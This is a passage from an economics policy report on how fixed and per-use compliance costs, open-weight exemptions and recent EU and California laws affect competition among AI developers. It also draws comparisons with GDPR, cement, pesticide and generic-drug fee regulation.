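Data is also a small part of most firms' spending, so production costs rose little. Even in software, the industry most affected, a 28% average increase in the cost of data raised production costs by only 0.62%. Halving the increase would have saved a firm about 0.3% of its costs, which would rarely decide whether it survived. But Demirer and colleagues measured only costs that grow with data, leaving out fixed costs such as the data protection officer. Their sample consisted of established customers of the cloud provider, so they couldn't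 measure how many firms never started.

Surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite put the total cost of complying with the GDPR at about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and up to $70 million for the largest. At those costs, a company with $50 million in revenue would pay 3.4% of its revenue, while one with $50 billion would pay 0.14%. This comparison is rough because the surveys covered different groups of firms and relied on self-reported data.

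### Why medium-sized firms spend the most on compliance

Across the American economy, the smallest firms don't spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance, as they would if fixed costs were all that mattered. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of wages that pays for work required by regulations, using detailed records of the jobs in each workplace and descriptions of the tasks in each job. The average share from 2002 to 2014 was between 1.34% and 3.33%, and the total in 2014 was $239 billion.

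In the published version, Trebbi and Zhang report that the share of wages spent on compliance is highest in firms with around 500 employees, where it is about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. If the smallest firms spent 2% of their wages on compliance, those with 500 employees would spend 2.9% and the largest would spend 2.5%, so the largest firms carry a heavier burden than the smallest by this measure.

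The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three explanations from the research: fixed costs, lighter rules for small firms, and uneven enforcement. Fixed costs can explain why the share falls between medium-sized and large firms. Exemptions can explain why it rises between small and medium-sized firms, even if every rule has a fixed cost. Suppose workers earn $60,000 a year, one rule costs $100,000 a year and applies to firms with at least 50 employees, and another costs $1.5 million and applies to firms with at least 500.

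| Employees | Wages | Compliance cost | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.2 million | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | $3 million | $100,000 | 3.3% |
| 500 | $30 million | $1.6 million | 5.3% |
| 5,000 | $300 million | $1.6 million | 0.5% |

If lawmakers applied both rules to the firm with 20 employees, it would owe more than its wage bill. A low share of spending among small firms therefore doesn't show that they could afford the rules that larger firms follow.

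Lenient enforcement would produce the same pattern as exemptions, since a small firm that ignores a rule because inspectors never visit has as few compliance staff as an exempt firm. The relationship between firm size and compliance spending can't by itself separate the effect of enforcement from that of the rules, but Trebbi and Zhang developed a statistical method to do so. Regulators do fine some small firms. Of the 1,730 public GDPR fines that Demirer and colleagues collected, a quarter were fines of under €2,000 on small businesses. These figures don't show how likely any one small firm is to be fined.

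The figures may also miss some compliance work. In a firm with five employees, the owner may fill in the forms at night, and job records would hardly show it. The estimates also leave out work by outside lawyers and accountants. Trebbi and colleagues cite industry surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, so this omission is probably small on average. It could matter more for firms too small to employ a lawyer. Finally, the data cover only existing firms, so they leave out founders who gave up after reading the rules.

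An AI startup covered by a frontier law can't expect the leniency a small restaurant gets, because so few companies train frontier models that a regulator could check all of them every year. Small AI firms would get the lighter burden seen in the American data mainly through exemptions written into the law.

### The thinner evidence on charges that grow with output

There is much less evidence on whether costs that grow with output change which firms stay in a market. Demirer and colleagues measured such a cost and found large effects on how much data firms kept, but they didn't measure exits or concentration. In the app market, lower advertising revenue per user acted like a per-use cost, but it began at the same time as the fixed costs, and nobody has separated their effects on the number of apps.

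Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2012), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, come closest to a direct comparison, because they studied a charge on carbon dioxide in the same cement industry. The charge grows with output, since a plant that makes more cement emits more. They also considered versions that return part of the money to producers as a subsidy for each tonne they make, or that charge imported cement for its emissions. But they simulated these policies with a model, so their results are predictions rather than observations of how companies responded.

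The best observed case of thinner margins changing a market's structure is still the one Symeonidis studied, where concentration rose after a British law ended price agreements. The margins there were reduced by tougher price competition rather than a regulatory charge, though both reduce the margin on each sale. The evidence that fixed costs harm small firms is therefore stronger than the evidence that per-use costs spare them.

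### When these results carry over to AI

A rule's effect on a firm depends first on how large its cost is compared with the firm's other fixed costs. Many app developers had almost no other fixed costs, so a few days of legal work could cost more than an app earned in a year. The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost a frontier developer no more than 1.34% of its investment in a model. Fine-tuners have small fixed costs apart from compliance, so they are much more like the app developers.

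The burden of compliance also depends on how quickly products become obsolete. If a pesticide sells for 15 years, $15 million of regulatory costs comes to $1 million a year. An AI developer that pays $600,000 to audit each model and replaces its model every six months spends $1.2 million a year.

Fast turnover also weakens one advantage of established firms. A cement plant can run for decades, so a company that built one before 1990 avoided the higher cost of entry for that long. An established AI developer has to pay for a new audit with each new model, just as a newcomer does. Its advantage lasts longer for work done once for the whole company, such as building a secure computing environment. Turnover makes the effect of lost entry harder to judge, too, because new developers may replace those a rule kept out soon after the rule changes, but the market could lose several generations of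 models before then.

The third condition is how easily foreign firms can supply the market. Cement is heavy and expensive to transport, which protects local producers from distant ones. AI companies can serve customers anywhere through the internet, so if a country's law applies only to developers based there, their foreign competitors gain. But the EU's privacy law applies to any company that serves people in the EU, and the AI Act also covers foreign developers that sell there.

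Under a law of that kind, a foreign developer may still find a fixed cost easier to bear. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 million a year. A startup with $50 million in revenue, all domestic, would spend 20% of it on the programme. A foreign competitor with the same sales in that country and $950 million elsewhere would spend 1%, and it might pay almost nothing extra if its own government already required the same work. The surviving pesticide companies' much larger business abroad gave them this kind of advantage. But a foreign developer that sells little in the country may leave rather than comply.

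## Why open-weight release depends on the form of the duty

A developer can't control downloaded copies of its model, so a law that requires it to filter every exchange effectively bans it from publishing the weights. The developer could still publish them under a law that requires a test before release, but doing so would be more expensive.

| Duty | Developer that keeps its weights private | Developer that publishes its weights | Host that runs a published model |
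|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate before release | Can do it and pay from sales | Can do it, but may have no sales | Too late, because the model is already public |
| Filter exchanges | Can do it | Only on its own service | On its own service |
| Log use and watch for misuse | Can do it | Only on its own service | On its own service |
| Report incidents | Can do it | Only incidents it hears about | Incidents on its own service |
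| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off | Can only stop offering downloads | Can stop serving it |

Some people run a private copy on their own computers. Nobody else can filter, log or switch off that copy.

If the FRONTIER Act passed and the government suspended a closed model, the developer could switch it off within hours. The developer of an open-weight model could take down the download page, but anyone with a copy of the model could keep using and sharing it. California's vetoed SB 1047 raised the same problem. An analysis for the State Assembly stressed that developers would need shutdown controls only for models they themselves controlled, so a developer could have complied while thousands of people went on running its published model.

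### One evaluation and three developers

Suppose a law requires a $1 million evaluation of each new model. Three developers have equally good models, and people use each model to process a trillion tokens a year.

- An API company keeps its weights private. It charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6 on serving them, so it has a margin of $4 million a year.
- A hosting company publishes its weights and also runs the model for paying customers. Other hosts can run the same model without having paid to train it, which pushes the price down to $7. The company serves 30% of the use and has a margin of $300,000.
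- A nonprofit publishes its weights and sells nothing.

A second law requires every host to run a filter that costs 50 cents per million tokens. In both open-weight cases, 20% of use is on private copies.

| | API company | Hosting company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before either law | $4 million | $300,000 | 0 |
| After paying for the evaluation | $3 million | −$700,000 | −$1 million |
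| Developer's own filter cost | $500,000 | $150,000 | 0 |
| Other hosts' filter cost | 0 | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Use that no filter covers | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The evaluation costs the hosting company more than three times its margin. Even if it served every user of its model at $7, it would earn only enough to pay for it. The nonprofit needs a donor to cover the cost. A company that profits from open models in some other way is in a better position. If a free model led customers to buy $10 million more of a chipmaker's chips, for example, and the chipmaker kept half of that, the evaluation would take a fifth of its gain. A large per-model cost could therefore leave open release mostly to companies that make their money elsewhere.

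The filter is easier for the hosting company to bear. It takes half the company's margin at first, but every other host pays the same amount per token, so hosts can pass most of the cost on to customers. However, the filter misses the 20% of use that is private, and people who want to misuse a model have the most reason to run it privately. If nine out of ten of them do, a duty on hosts covers 80% of all use but at most 10% of the misuse.

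### What the EU waives for open models

The EU's AI Act reduces the per-model cost of some open releases. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes the Act as exempting open-source models from disclosure and documentation requirements, but denying the exemption to products that make money. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer then doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or an information pack for firms that build on the model, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

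The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which carry the larger compliance costs. Their developers have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. A developer that publishes them can pay for the evaluation, but it can't rely on filters to reduce the risks, because other people can run the model without the filters. It has to make the model safe enough without them, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. The duty to protect the weights from theft serves no purpose once the developer has published them.

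The commercial limit is harder to apply. The nonprofit in the example would qualify for the exemption, and the API company wouldn't. The hosting company can probably keep the exemption if its free download is complete and customers can choose whether to buy its hosting. A developer that forbids some commercial uses of its model, as Qiu and colleagues note Meta did with Llama, probably can't, although companies commonly call such models open-source.

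Under EU rules, someone who fine-tunes an open model takes on duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, and those duties cover only the change. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit is about $4 million of computing at the prices assumed earlier, while a typical fine-tuning run would cost under $125,000. This spares almost every fine-tuner a fixed cost that many couldn't pay. But a short fine-tuning run, far below the limit, can also remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so the compute used for a change is a poor guide to how much more dangerous it makes the model.

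### How California fitted two laws to actual control

In 2026 California's legislators reworked two laws that had assumed a single company controls its product after release. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) draws from such cases the general rule that duties should depend on what each party actually knows and controls.

One of the laws requires providers of operating systems to ask for users' ages and pass an age range on to apps. Apple can do this for the iPhone, but a version of Linux maintained by volunteers may have no user accounts. A 2026 bill, AB 1856, exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, share and modify it. This removes the fixed cost of building an age-checking system for projects that couldn't pay it, but nobody then checks the ages of their users.

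The other law, the California AI Transparency Act, covers AI systems that generate images, video or audio. Providers must embed a hidden label in the output and offer a free tool that detects it. According to a June 2026 analysis for the California State Assembly, the law originally required a provider to make its licensees promise to keep the label, and to revoke a licence if it knew the licensee had removed the label.

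GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied that the coalition had misunderstood free-software licences, and that the AI systems in question weren't free software anyway. Some well-known free-software licences end automatically when a user breaks their terms, which supports Kühn. But many developers release models under permissive licences that give them no right to revoke the licence over a missing label.

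The final version, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), if a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. A licensee that receives a notice must fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, the provider reports it to the attorney general. The provider doesn't have to monitor or investigate anyone. Open developers couldn't perform the earlier duty, but under this one their compliance cost is at most that of sending a notice and a report for each breach they learn about.

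SB 1000 also gave small developers a new fixed cost by removing the old law's threshold, which limited it to systems with more than a million monthly users. A post on the blog The Build, written while the bill was pending, gives the example of someone who adapts an image model, uploads it to a public site, and would then have every duty in the law. Two provisions reduce the burden. A developer can point users to another company's detection tool instead of building one, and it has to label output only as far as is technically feasible. It's unclear how much the second provision excuses, because the law calls for a label that is extraordinarily difficult to remove, but anyone with the weights can delete the step that adds it. The fine is $5,000 for each day of a violation, so a non-compliant model left online for a month could cost its developer $150,000.

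Sites that offer models for download have their own duty, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). From 1 January 2027, a date that TechInformed confirms, they may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the labels. The word "knowingly" greatly affects the cost. If Hugging Face had to check each of its 900,000 or more models, it would pay at least $9 million at $10 per model, or at least $900 million at $1,000 per model. The Build expects sites to avoid careful checks by using automatic filters, blocking Californians or requiring a declaration from everyone who uploads. Any of these could make small developers' models harder to find, even if those developers had done nothing wrong.

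### The open-weight letter and the case for testing

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the letter responded to the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

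*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft hosts, argues that open weights widen access, increase competition and let customers avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of its weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that closed models can also fail or leak, and that openness lets more people find weaknesses and build defences.

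Many signatories would gain from free models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, and Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI and Fireworks AI rent out computers or run models for customers. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that developers of closed models stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. OpenAI then signed the letter, which was consistent with its warnings because the letter also acknowledges the risks.

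In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said the company had never advocated banning open weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the likely attackers aren't legitimate American businesses. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo safety tests before release, with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities.

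Because a developer can't take back published weights, a mistake in an evaluation does more harm when the model is open. Suppose an evaluation has a 5% chance of missing an ability that will cause $100 million of harm a month. If a closed developer notices and withdraws the model after one month, the expected harm is $5 million. If people keep using an open model for two years, the expected harm is $120 million. Halving the chance of a miss would be worth $2.5 million for the closed model and $60 million for the open one. This is a reason to test open models more thoroughly, although their developers often have less revenue to pay for it.

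The calculation assumes that the open model makes the harm possible. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, another release adds much less risk. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to defenders. The letter says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses, which is plausible for software, where a company can often install a patch quickly. Amodei doubts that this holds for biology. A capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence such as a vaccination campaign takes years. He proposes testing each model rather than deciding such questions in advance, and he mentions research that may make open models safer.

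Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also wants the same standards for open and closed models, with a narrow exemption for genuine non-commercial research. In the earlier example, that exemption might cover the university's experimental model but not the hosting company's. An exemption for less capable models would cover both if neither was dangerous, which matches the risk more closely than one based on who released the model and why.

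### When an exemption leads a developer to publish

A law that exempts open models gives developers a reason to publish their weights, and the strength of that reason depends on how the law defines "open". Qiu and colleagues model this choice with two firms, one that has a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use.

First, the regulator announces how open a model must be to qualify for the exemption, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). It also sets a cost that the developer pays only if its model doesn't qualify. Next, the two firms bargain over how to share revenue. The developer chooses how open to make the model, and finally the specialist improves it. Improvement costs less when the model is more open. The developer's profit is

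profit = [*e* × *w* + *d* × (1 − *w*)] × *R* − *B* × *w* − *k* × *R* × (1 − *w*) − *p*

where *w* is how open the model is, *R* the revenue from the improved product, *d* the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, and *e* what it gains in reputation from an open one. *B* is the model's starting performance, which also sets the cost of preparing an open release. *k* is the cost of running the model, and *p* is the regulatory cost, which falls to zero if *w* meets the definition of "open". More openness gives up shared revenue and adds release costs, but it builds reputation and leaves others to pay for running the model.

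Suppose the model would bring in $10 million without improvement, *d* is 50%, *e* is 10% and *k* is 1%. A closed developer earns $4.9 million before the regulatory cost. If it opens the model to 0.3, the specialist raises revenue to about $11 million, but the developer earns only $1.1 million. If it opens the model to 0.8, it loses $5.6 million. The table shows the developer's best choice under a lenient and a strict definition, assuming the revenue split stays the same.

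| Cost imposed only on models that don't qualify | "Open" means at least 0.3 | "Open" means at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays closed, earns $4.9 million | Stays closed, earns $4.9 million |
| $2 million | Stays closed, earns $2.9 million | Stays closed, earns $2.9 million |
| $4.5 million | Opens, earns $1.1 million | Stays closed, earns $0.4 million |
| $6 million | Opens, earns $1.1 million | Leaves the market |

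An exemption from a $1 million evaluation wouldn't persuade this developer to publish, because the cost it avoids has to exceed $3.8 million. Under the strict definition, no cost would persuade it, because it prefers to pay or, once the cost is too high, to leave the market. Qiu and colleagues call the cases where it pays and stays closed a deadweight loss, since the rule lowers profits without making any model more open.

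They also find that a rule can leave both firms better off when the model is weak, because a weak model earns little when closed and gains a lot from a specialist's work. In one of their examples, the specialist barely improves the model without regulation, raising its performance from 0.1 to 0.102 on the paper's scale. The penalty for staying closed also changes the bargain between the firms, so that the developer gets a larger share of the bigger revenue and accepts more openness. With a stronger model, the developer gives up too much revenue to come out ahead, and greater openness moves profit from the developer to the specialist.

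The incentive to publish depends on the exemption. If the fixed cost were the same for open and closed models, the developer in the table would still prefer to stay closed. A developer that preferred to publish for other reasons but earned only $1.1 million from doing so would be among the first to leave the market. The economic model also includes only one developer, so it leaves out the possibility of losing customers to a rival's free AI model. Most importantly for a safety regulator, it assumes that greater openness and performance are generally good, so it can show whether an exemption would lead a developer to publish but not whether publishing would be safe.

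### When a rule on specialists makes AI less safe

If developers can't control published copies, lawmakers might put all the safety duties on the firms that use them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that this can reduce safety if the required standard is too low.

Their simplest model again has a developer and a specialist. The developer does some safety work, the specialist adds more, and customers pay more for a safer product. Suppose each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Each firm then adds safety until its marginal cost reaches half a unit of revenue. This happens when each has added 0.25, so the final product has a safety level of 0.5.

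If the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the developer can stop all its own safety work and still collect half the revenue, because the specialist must reach that level regardless. The developer's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245, while safety falls slightly. Laufer and colleagues use the 0.49 standard as their example, and the other rows follow from the same equations.

| Minimum for specialist | Minimum for developer | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
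|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 | None | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 | None | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 | None | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.30 changes nothing because both firms prefer to do more. A minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter. A minimum of 1 for the specialist alone doubles safety but takes all of its profit, and any further cost would drive it out. When the developer must also reach 0.5, safety is just as high and both firms earn more than they did without a law. Neither firm would have done this much voluntarily, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have saved money by doing less than it had promised.

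Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak standard will backfire. In another example with three specialists, where the firms choose both safety and performance, a rule on specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

These results hold only if the specialist can replace the developer's safety work. That assumption is reasonable for rude or inaccurate answers, which an application builder can test for and correct. It's less reasonable for knowledge of how to make a weapon, which a developer can leave out of the training data but a host can only block on its own service. If the specialist couldn't meet the standard alone, the developer would have to keep doing some of the safety work or lose its revenue.

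The proof also requires the developer to earn money from the specialist's product. A nonprofit that gives its model away doesn't, so in this model it does no safety work even without a law, and a rule on specialists cannot reduce its safety work further. In reality, it may do safety work because of its reputation or values. The backfiring result is therefore most relevant to developers that sell access or take a share of their customers' revenue. For published models, the better reason to keep a duty on the developer is that only the developer can act before release.

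### What open weights do to competition

Open weights make it much cheaper to start a hosting or application business, because the new firm doesn't have to train a model. The letter's claim that this increases competition comes from companies that would benefit, but Amodei, whose company competes with open models, agrees that it does for at least some uses. Constellation Research's *Anthropic*, an analyst's note on his reply, reports that businesses facing high bills for closed models are increasingly considering open ones.

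The same price competition can weaken other developers. In the earlier example, a developer with $40 million in fixed costs and a $4 margin on each million tokens broke even at 10 trillion tokens a year. If hosts offered an equally good open model and pushed the margin down to $1, the developer would need to sell 40 trillion. A large company could survive by staying ahead of the open models or by earning money elsewhere. A mid-sized one selling access to a slightly worse model might have to close, having lost more to competition from the free model than it would have lost to most compliance costs.

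Concentration therefore depends on whether a regulator counts models or hosts. Suppose ten equal hosts run one open model that has 60% of all use, and two closed developers have 20% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1,160 if each host counts as a separate firm, but 4,400 if the ten hosts count as one. Customers can switch between hosts easily, which keeps prices down. But all ten hosts share any flaw in the model and depend on its developer to release the next one.

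A costly per-model duty would reduce this competition if it stopped the developer from releasing the model. A filtering duty on hosts would usually do less harm, because they can pass on the cost. A duty on hosts could still favour large ones if each host had to build its own filter or test every model it offered. Testing 100 models at $20,000 each would cost a host $2 million, giving it a reason to drop the less popular ones.

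Constellation Research reports that open models come mostly from China, and that many American ones are catching up. Amodei estimates that distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. If a dangerous ability appears in a downloadable model a few months after it appears in a closed one, filters on the closed model delay its misuse by only those few months.

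An American evaluation duty wouldn't bind a Chinese developer that only puts its weights online, so the fixed cost would fall mainly on its American competitors. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because preventing them is in its own interest. Without that cooperation, the United States could still require American hosts to filter or test Chinese models. A host would then face the same cost whichever country's model it ran, but the requirement wouldn't cover copies people run privately.

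## Which harms justify a fixed cost, and how regulators scale or share it

A rule that drives developers out of a market doesn't always leave society worse off, because a market can have too many firms and some harms fall when there are fewer AI models. Other harms depend on how much people use AI, and closing a developer does little to reduce those because its customers switch to other developers.

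### When a market has too many firms

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, compared the number of firms that enter a market freely with the number that would be best for customers and firms together. A new firm counts all its sales as a gain, but it takes some of them from competitors, which Mankiw and Whinston call *business stealing*. Society pays another set of start-up costs and may get only a small increase in total sales. Mankiw and Whinston prove that when firms sell identical products above marginal cost and each new firm makes the others sell less, free entry tends to produce too many firms and never leaves the market more than one firm short.

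The excess can be large. In the free-entry model used earlier, ignoring rounding,

(number that enter + 1)² = (best number + 1)³

so if three firms would be best, seven enter, and if eight would be best, 26 enter. In the earlier market with nine firms, four would be best. *Free Exit And Social Inefficiency* extends the result to markets where demand has fallen, and finds that too few firms may leave voluntarily.

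Mankiw and Whinston conclude that a government could improve such a market with an entry tax, such as a licensing fee. An audit differs from a tax because it uses up the auditors' time, whereas a government can spend a fee on something else. The table adds a cost of 1 per firm or 1 per unit sold to the earlier nine-firm market and shows the total gain to customers, firms and the government, before counting any harm the rule prevents.

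| | Firms | Total gain if the cost is a fee | Total gain if the cost is work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 9 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Fixed cost of 1 per firm | 6 | 43.0 | 37.0 |
| Per-use cost of 1 per unit | 8 | 40.0 | 32.0 |

The fixed fee makes society better off even if it prevents no harm. The six remaining firms spend 6 on the fixed duty, but it costs society 3.5 because society saves the start-up costs of the three firms that left. The per-use duty costs society 8.5, slightly more than the 8 that firms spend, because higher prices also reduce sales.

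This result is weaker when products differ. A newcomer that offers something new benefits customers by more than it can charge them, and Mankiw and Whinston show that this extra benefit can outweigh business stealing, so that too few firms enter. Business stealing probably outweighs the extra benefit for a tenth general chatbot, but not for the only good model for a little-used language. If competition pushes prices close to cost, the gain from having fewer firms also shrinks towards zero as start-up costs fall, so there is little reason to want fewer fine-tuners, whose start-up costs are small.

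Shared ownership also changes the result. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) find in *Free entry* that when firms hold stakes in one another or share investors, entry is often too low, and a higher entry cost reduces it further. Google competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, so the finding could apply to frontier AI.

### Matching the charge to the harm

Economists usually recommend taxing each unit of a harmful activity by the harm it causes. *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities* (Carlton and Loury, 1980) shows that a tax on each unit of output generally isn't enough when the harm depends on both the number of firms and how much each produces. Its example is a steel furnace that pollutes when it starts up, however much steel it then makes. A tax per tonne raises the cost of every tonne equally, so it doesn't change the size at which a mill makes steel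 most cheaply. The tax reduces the number of mills but can't also make each one the right size. A government can correct both by adding a lump-sum charge or subsidy for each firm.

For AI, the harm in a year might be

harm = *n* × (*r* + *h* × *q*)

where *n* is the number of models, *r* the expected harm from each model's existence, *h* the harm from each exchange and *q* the number of exchanges per model. In Carlton and Loury's model, the right charges are then *h* for each exchange and *r* for each model. If *r* is zero, only total use matters and a per-use charge is enough.

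Theft of a model's weights belongs mostly in *r*, because a thief can steal a model that has no customers. Loss of control also belongs mostly in *r*, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine a company's internal use of its models. Fraud and bad advice belong in *h*. Some risks belong partly in each. If a company keeps five models in one secure environment, its theft risk is closer to that of one model than five, and the risk of losing control of a model grows with the amount of work the company gives it.

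Suppose a large developer handles 100 billion exchanges a year and a small one handles a billion. If both take in $14,000 of revenue per million exchanges and keep 15% as profit, the large developer makes $210 million a year and the small one makes $2.1 million. Each has one model, with a 0.2% chance per year of a theft or loss of control that does $10 billion of damage. Fraud and bad advice cost the public $50 per million exchanges. In each column, the flat charge and the per-use charge both raise an amount equal to the total harm.

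| | Theft and loss of control | Fraud and bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the large developer | $20 million | $5 million |
| Harm from the small developer | $20 million | $50,000 |
| Flat charge on each developer | $20 million | $2.5 million |
| Per-use charge on the large developer | $39.6 million | $5 million |
| Per-use charge on the small developer | $396,000 | $50,000 |

For theft and loss of control, the flat charge matches the harm. It drives out the small developer, which benefits society unless customers value that developer's model at nearly $18 million a year more than the alternatives. Under a per-use charge, the small developer would stay and pay $396,000 while imposing a risk of $20 million. For fraud, the flat charge closes a developer that causes only $50,000 of harm. Closing it wouldn't prevent that harm, because its users would probably move to the large developer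 and the fraud would move with them.

A government can charge less than the full $20 million. An audit that costs $1 million and halves the risk prevents $10 million of harm a year at either developer, and the small one can afford it. The case for auditing both depends on their models being equally dangerous. If a thief could do only $10 million of damage with the small developer's model, its yearly risk would be $20,000 and a $1 million audit would be a waste. Whether a flat duty applies should therefore depend on what a model can do.

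Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, replies to Carlton and Loury that a government can avoid the lump sum by taxing the harm. The owner of a furnace that pollutes when it starts up would then pay for that pollution directly. Kohn (1986) also points out that Carlton and Loury's tax falls on output, not emissions. Unlike a tax on output, a tax on harm rewards a firm for becoming cleaner. In AI, a charge per token would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one, while liability for fraud would cost the careful developer less.

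However, liability works badly for rare disasters, because a developer worth $100 million can't pay for $10 billion of damage. That is a reason to require safety work in advance. Spulber also finds that applying the same pollution limit to every firm leads to too many firms and too much pollution, because firms don't pay for the pollution that the limit still allows. An audit requirement has a similar weakness, because after the audit in the example, each model still carries a $10 million risk that its developer doesn't pay for.

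### The case for keeping more developers

If most people rely on one model, a single flaw can affect them all. The harm may then grow faster than use, because nobody has a working alternative. In Carlton and Loury's model, if harm grows with the square of a firm's output, the government should tax output but pay each firm a lump sum. This is equivalent to exempting half of each firm's output from the tax. The lump sum is a fixed subsidy instead of a fixed charge, so it keeps more firms in the market.

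Both kinds of risk can exist together. Suppose each model adds $20 million a year in expected harm from theft or loss of control. Each also has a 1% yearly chance of a serious flaw, which would do $10 billion of damage if everyone used that model and a quarter as much if half of them did. With *n* developers with equal market shares, the total expected harm in millions of dollars a year is 20*n* + 100/*n*. This is 120 with one developer, 90 with two and 210 with ten, so two would be safest. If the chance of a flaw were 10%, seven would be safest. But this assumes that flaws occur independently, and developers that train on similar data or copy one another's methods may share flaws.

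Having fewer developers also gives the remaining ones more power. Mankiw and Whinston count a dollar of profit as equal to a dollar saved by customers. In the nine-firm market, cutting the number of firms to four raises the total gain from 40.5 to 44, but the customers' part falls from 40.5 to 32 while the firms' part rises from zero to 12. The calculation also leaves out political influence. Four developers that supply most of a country's AI could have a lot of influence over what people read and which laws pass. There is no agreed way to put a dollar value on that influence, so a government might reasonably accept some extra risk of theft to avoid it.

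### What happened when America changed its generic-drug fees

Regulators in other industries have had to decide how to divide their costs between large and small firms. Since 2012, makers of generic drugs have paid the US drug regulator, the FDA, to review their applications and inspect their factories. At first, 70% of the money came from yearly charges on factories, regardless of how much each factory sold. Small firms got no discount, and a factory had to pay even if the FDA hadn't yet approved any of its drugs.

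*Economic Impacts of the Generic Drug User Fee Act Fee Structure* found that the ten largest companies held nearly half of all approvals but paid about 14% of the factory fees. It called the fees regressive, meaning they weighed most heavily on small firms. Berndt, Conti and Murphy (2018), in *The Generic Drug User Fee Amendments*, found that the number of factories fell by about 10% to 11% between 2013 and 2017. The fees may have contributed, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from other changes in the industry.

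Congress changed the fees from October 2017. The shares below come from the FDA.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fees from factories | 70% | 27% |
| Share from one-time application fees | 30% | 38% |
| Share from a new yearly fee on owners of approved drugs | None | 35% |
| Factories that only make drugs for other companies | Full factory fee | One third of it |

The FDA's reason was that the owners of approved drugs have the revenue. It also stopped charging factories that were waiting for their first approval. The new yearly fee has three tiers based on how many approvals a company owns. In the first year, a large company paid $1,590,792 and a small one paid $159,079 (FDA, 2017). The table uses the current fees, from RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

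| Approvals owned | Yearly fee | Fee per approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $192,729 | $192,729 |
| 5 | $192,729 | $38,546 |
| 6 | $770,916 | $128,486 |
| 19 | $770,916 | $40,575 |
| 20 | $1,927,291 | $96,365 |
| 500 | $1,927,291 | $3,855 |

The tiers help small companies but don't remove the advantage of size. A company with one approval still pays 50 times as much per drug as one with 500. The tiers also create jumps in cost like those at an AI coverage threshold, since a company that gets its twentieth approval pays almost $1.2 million more a year.

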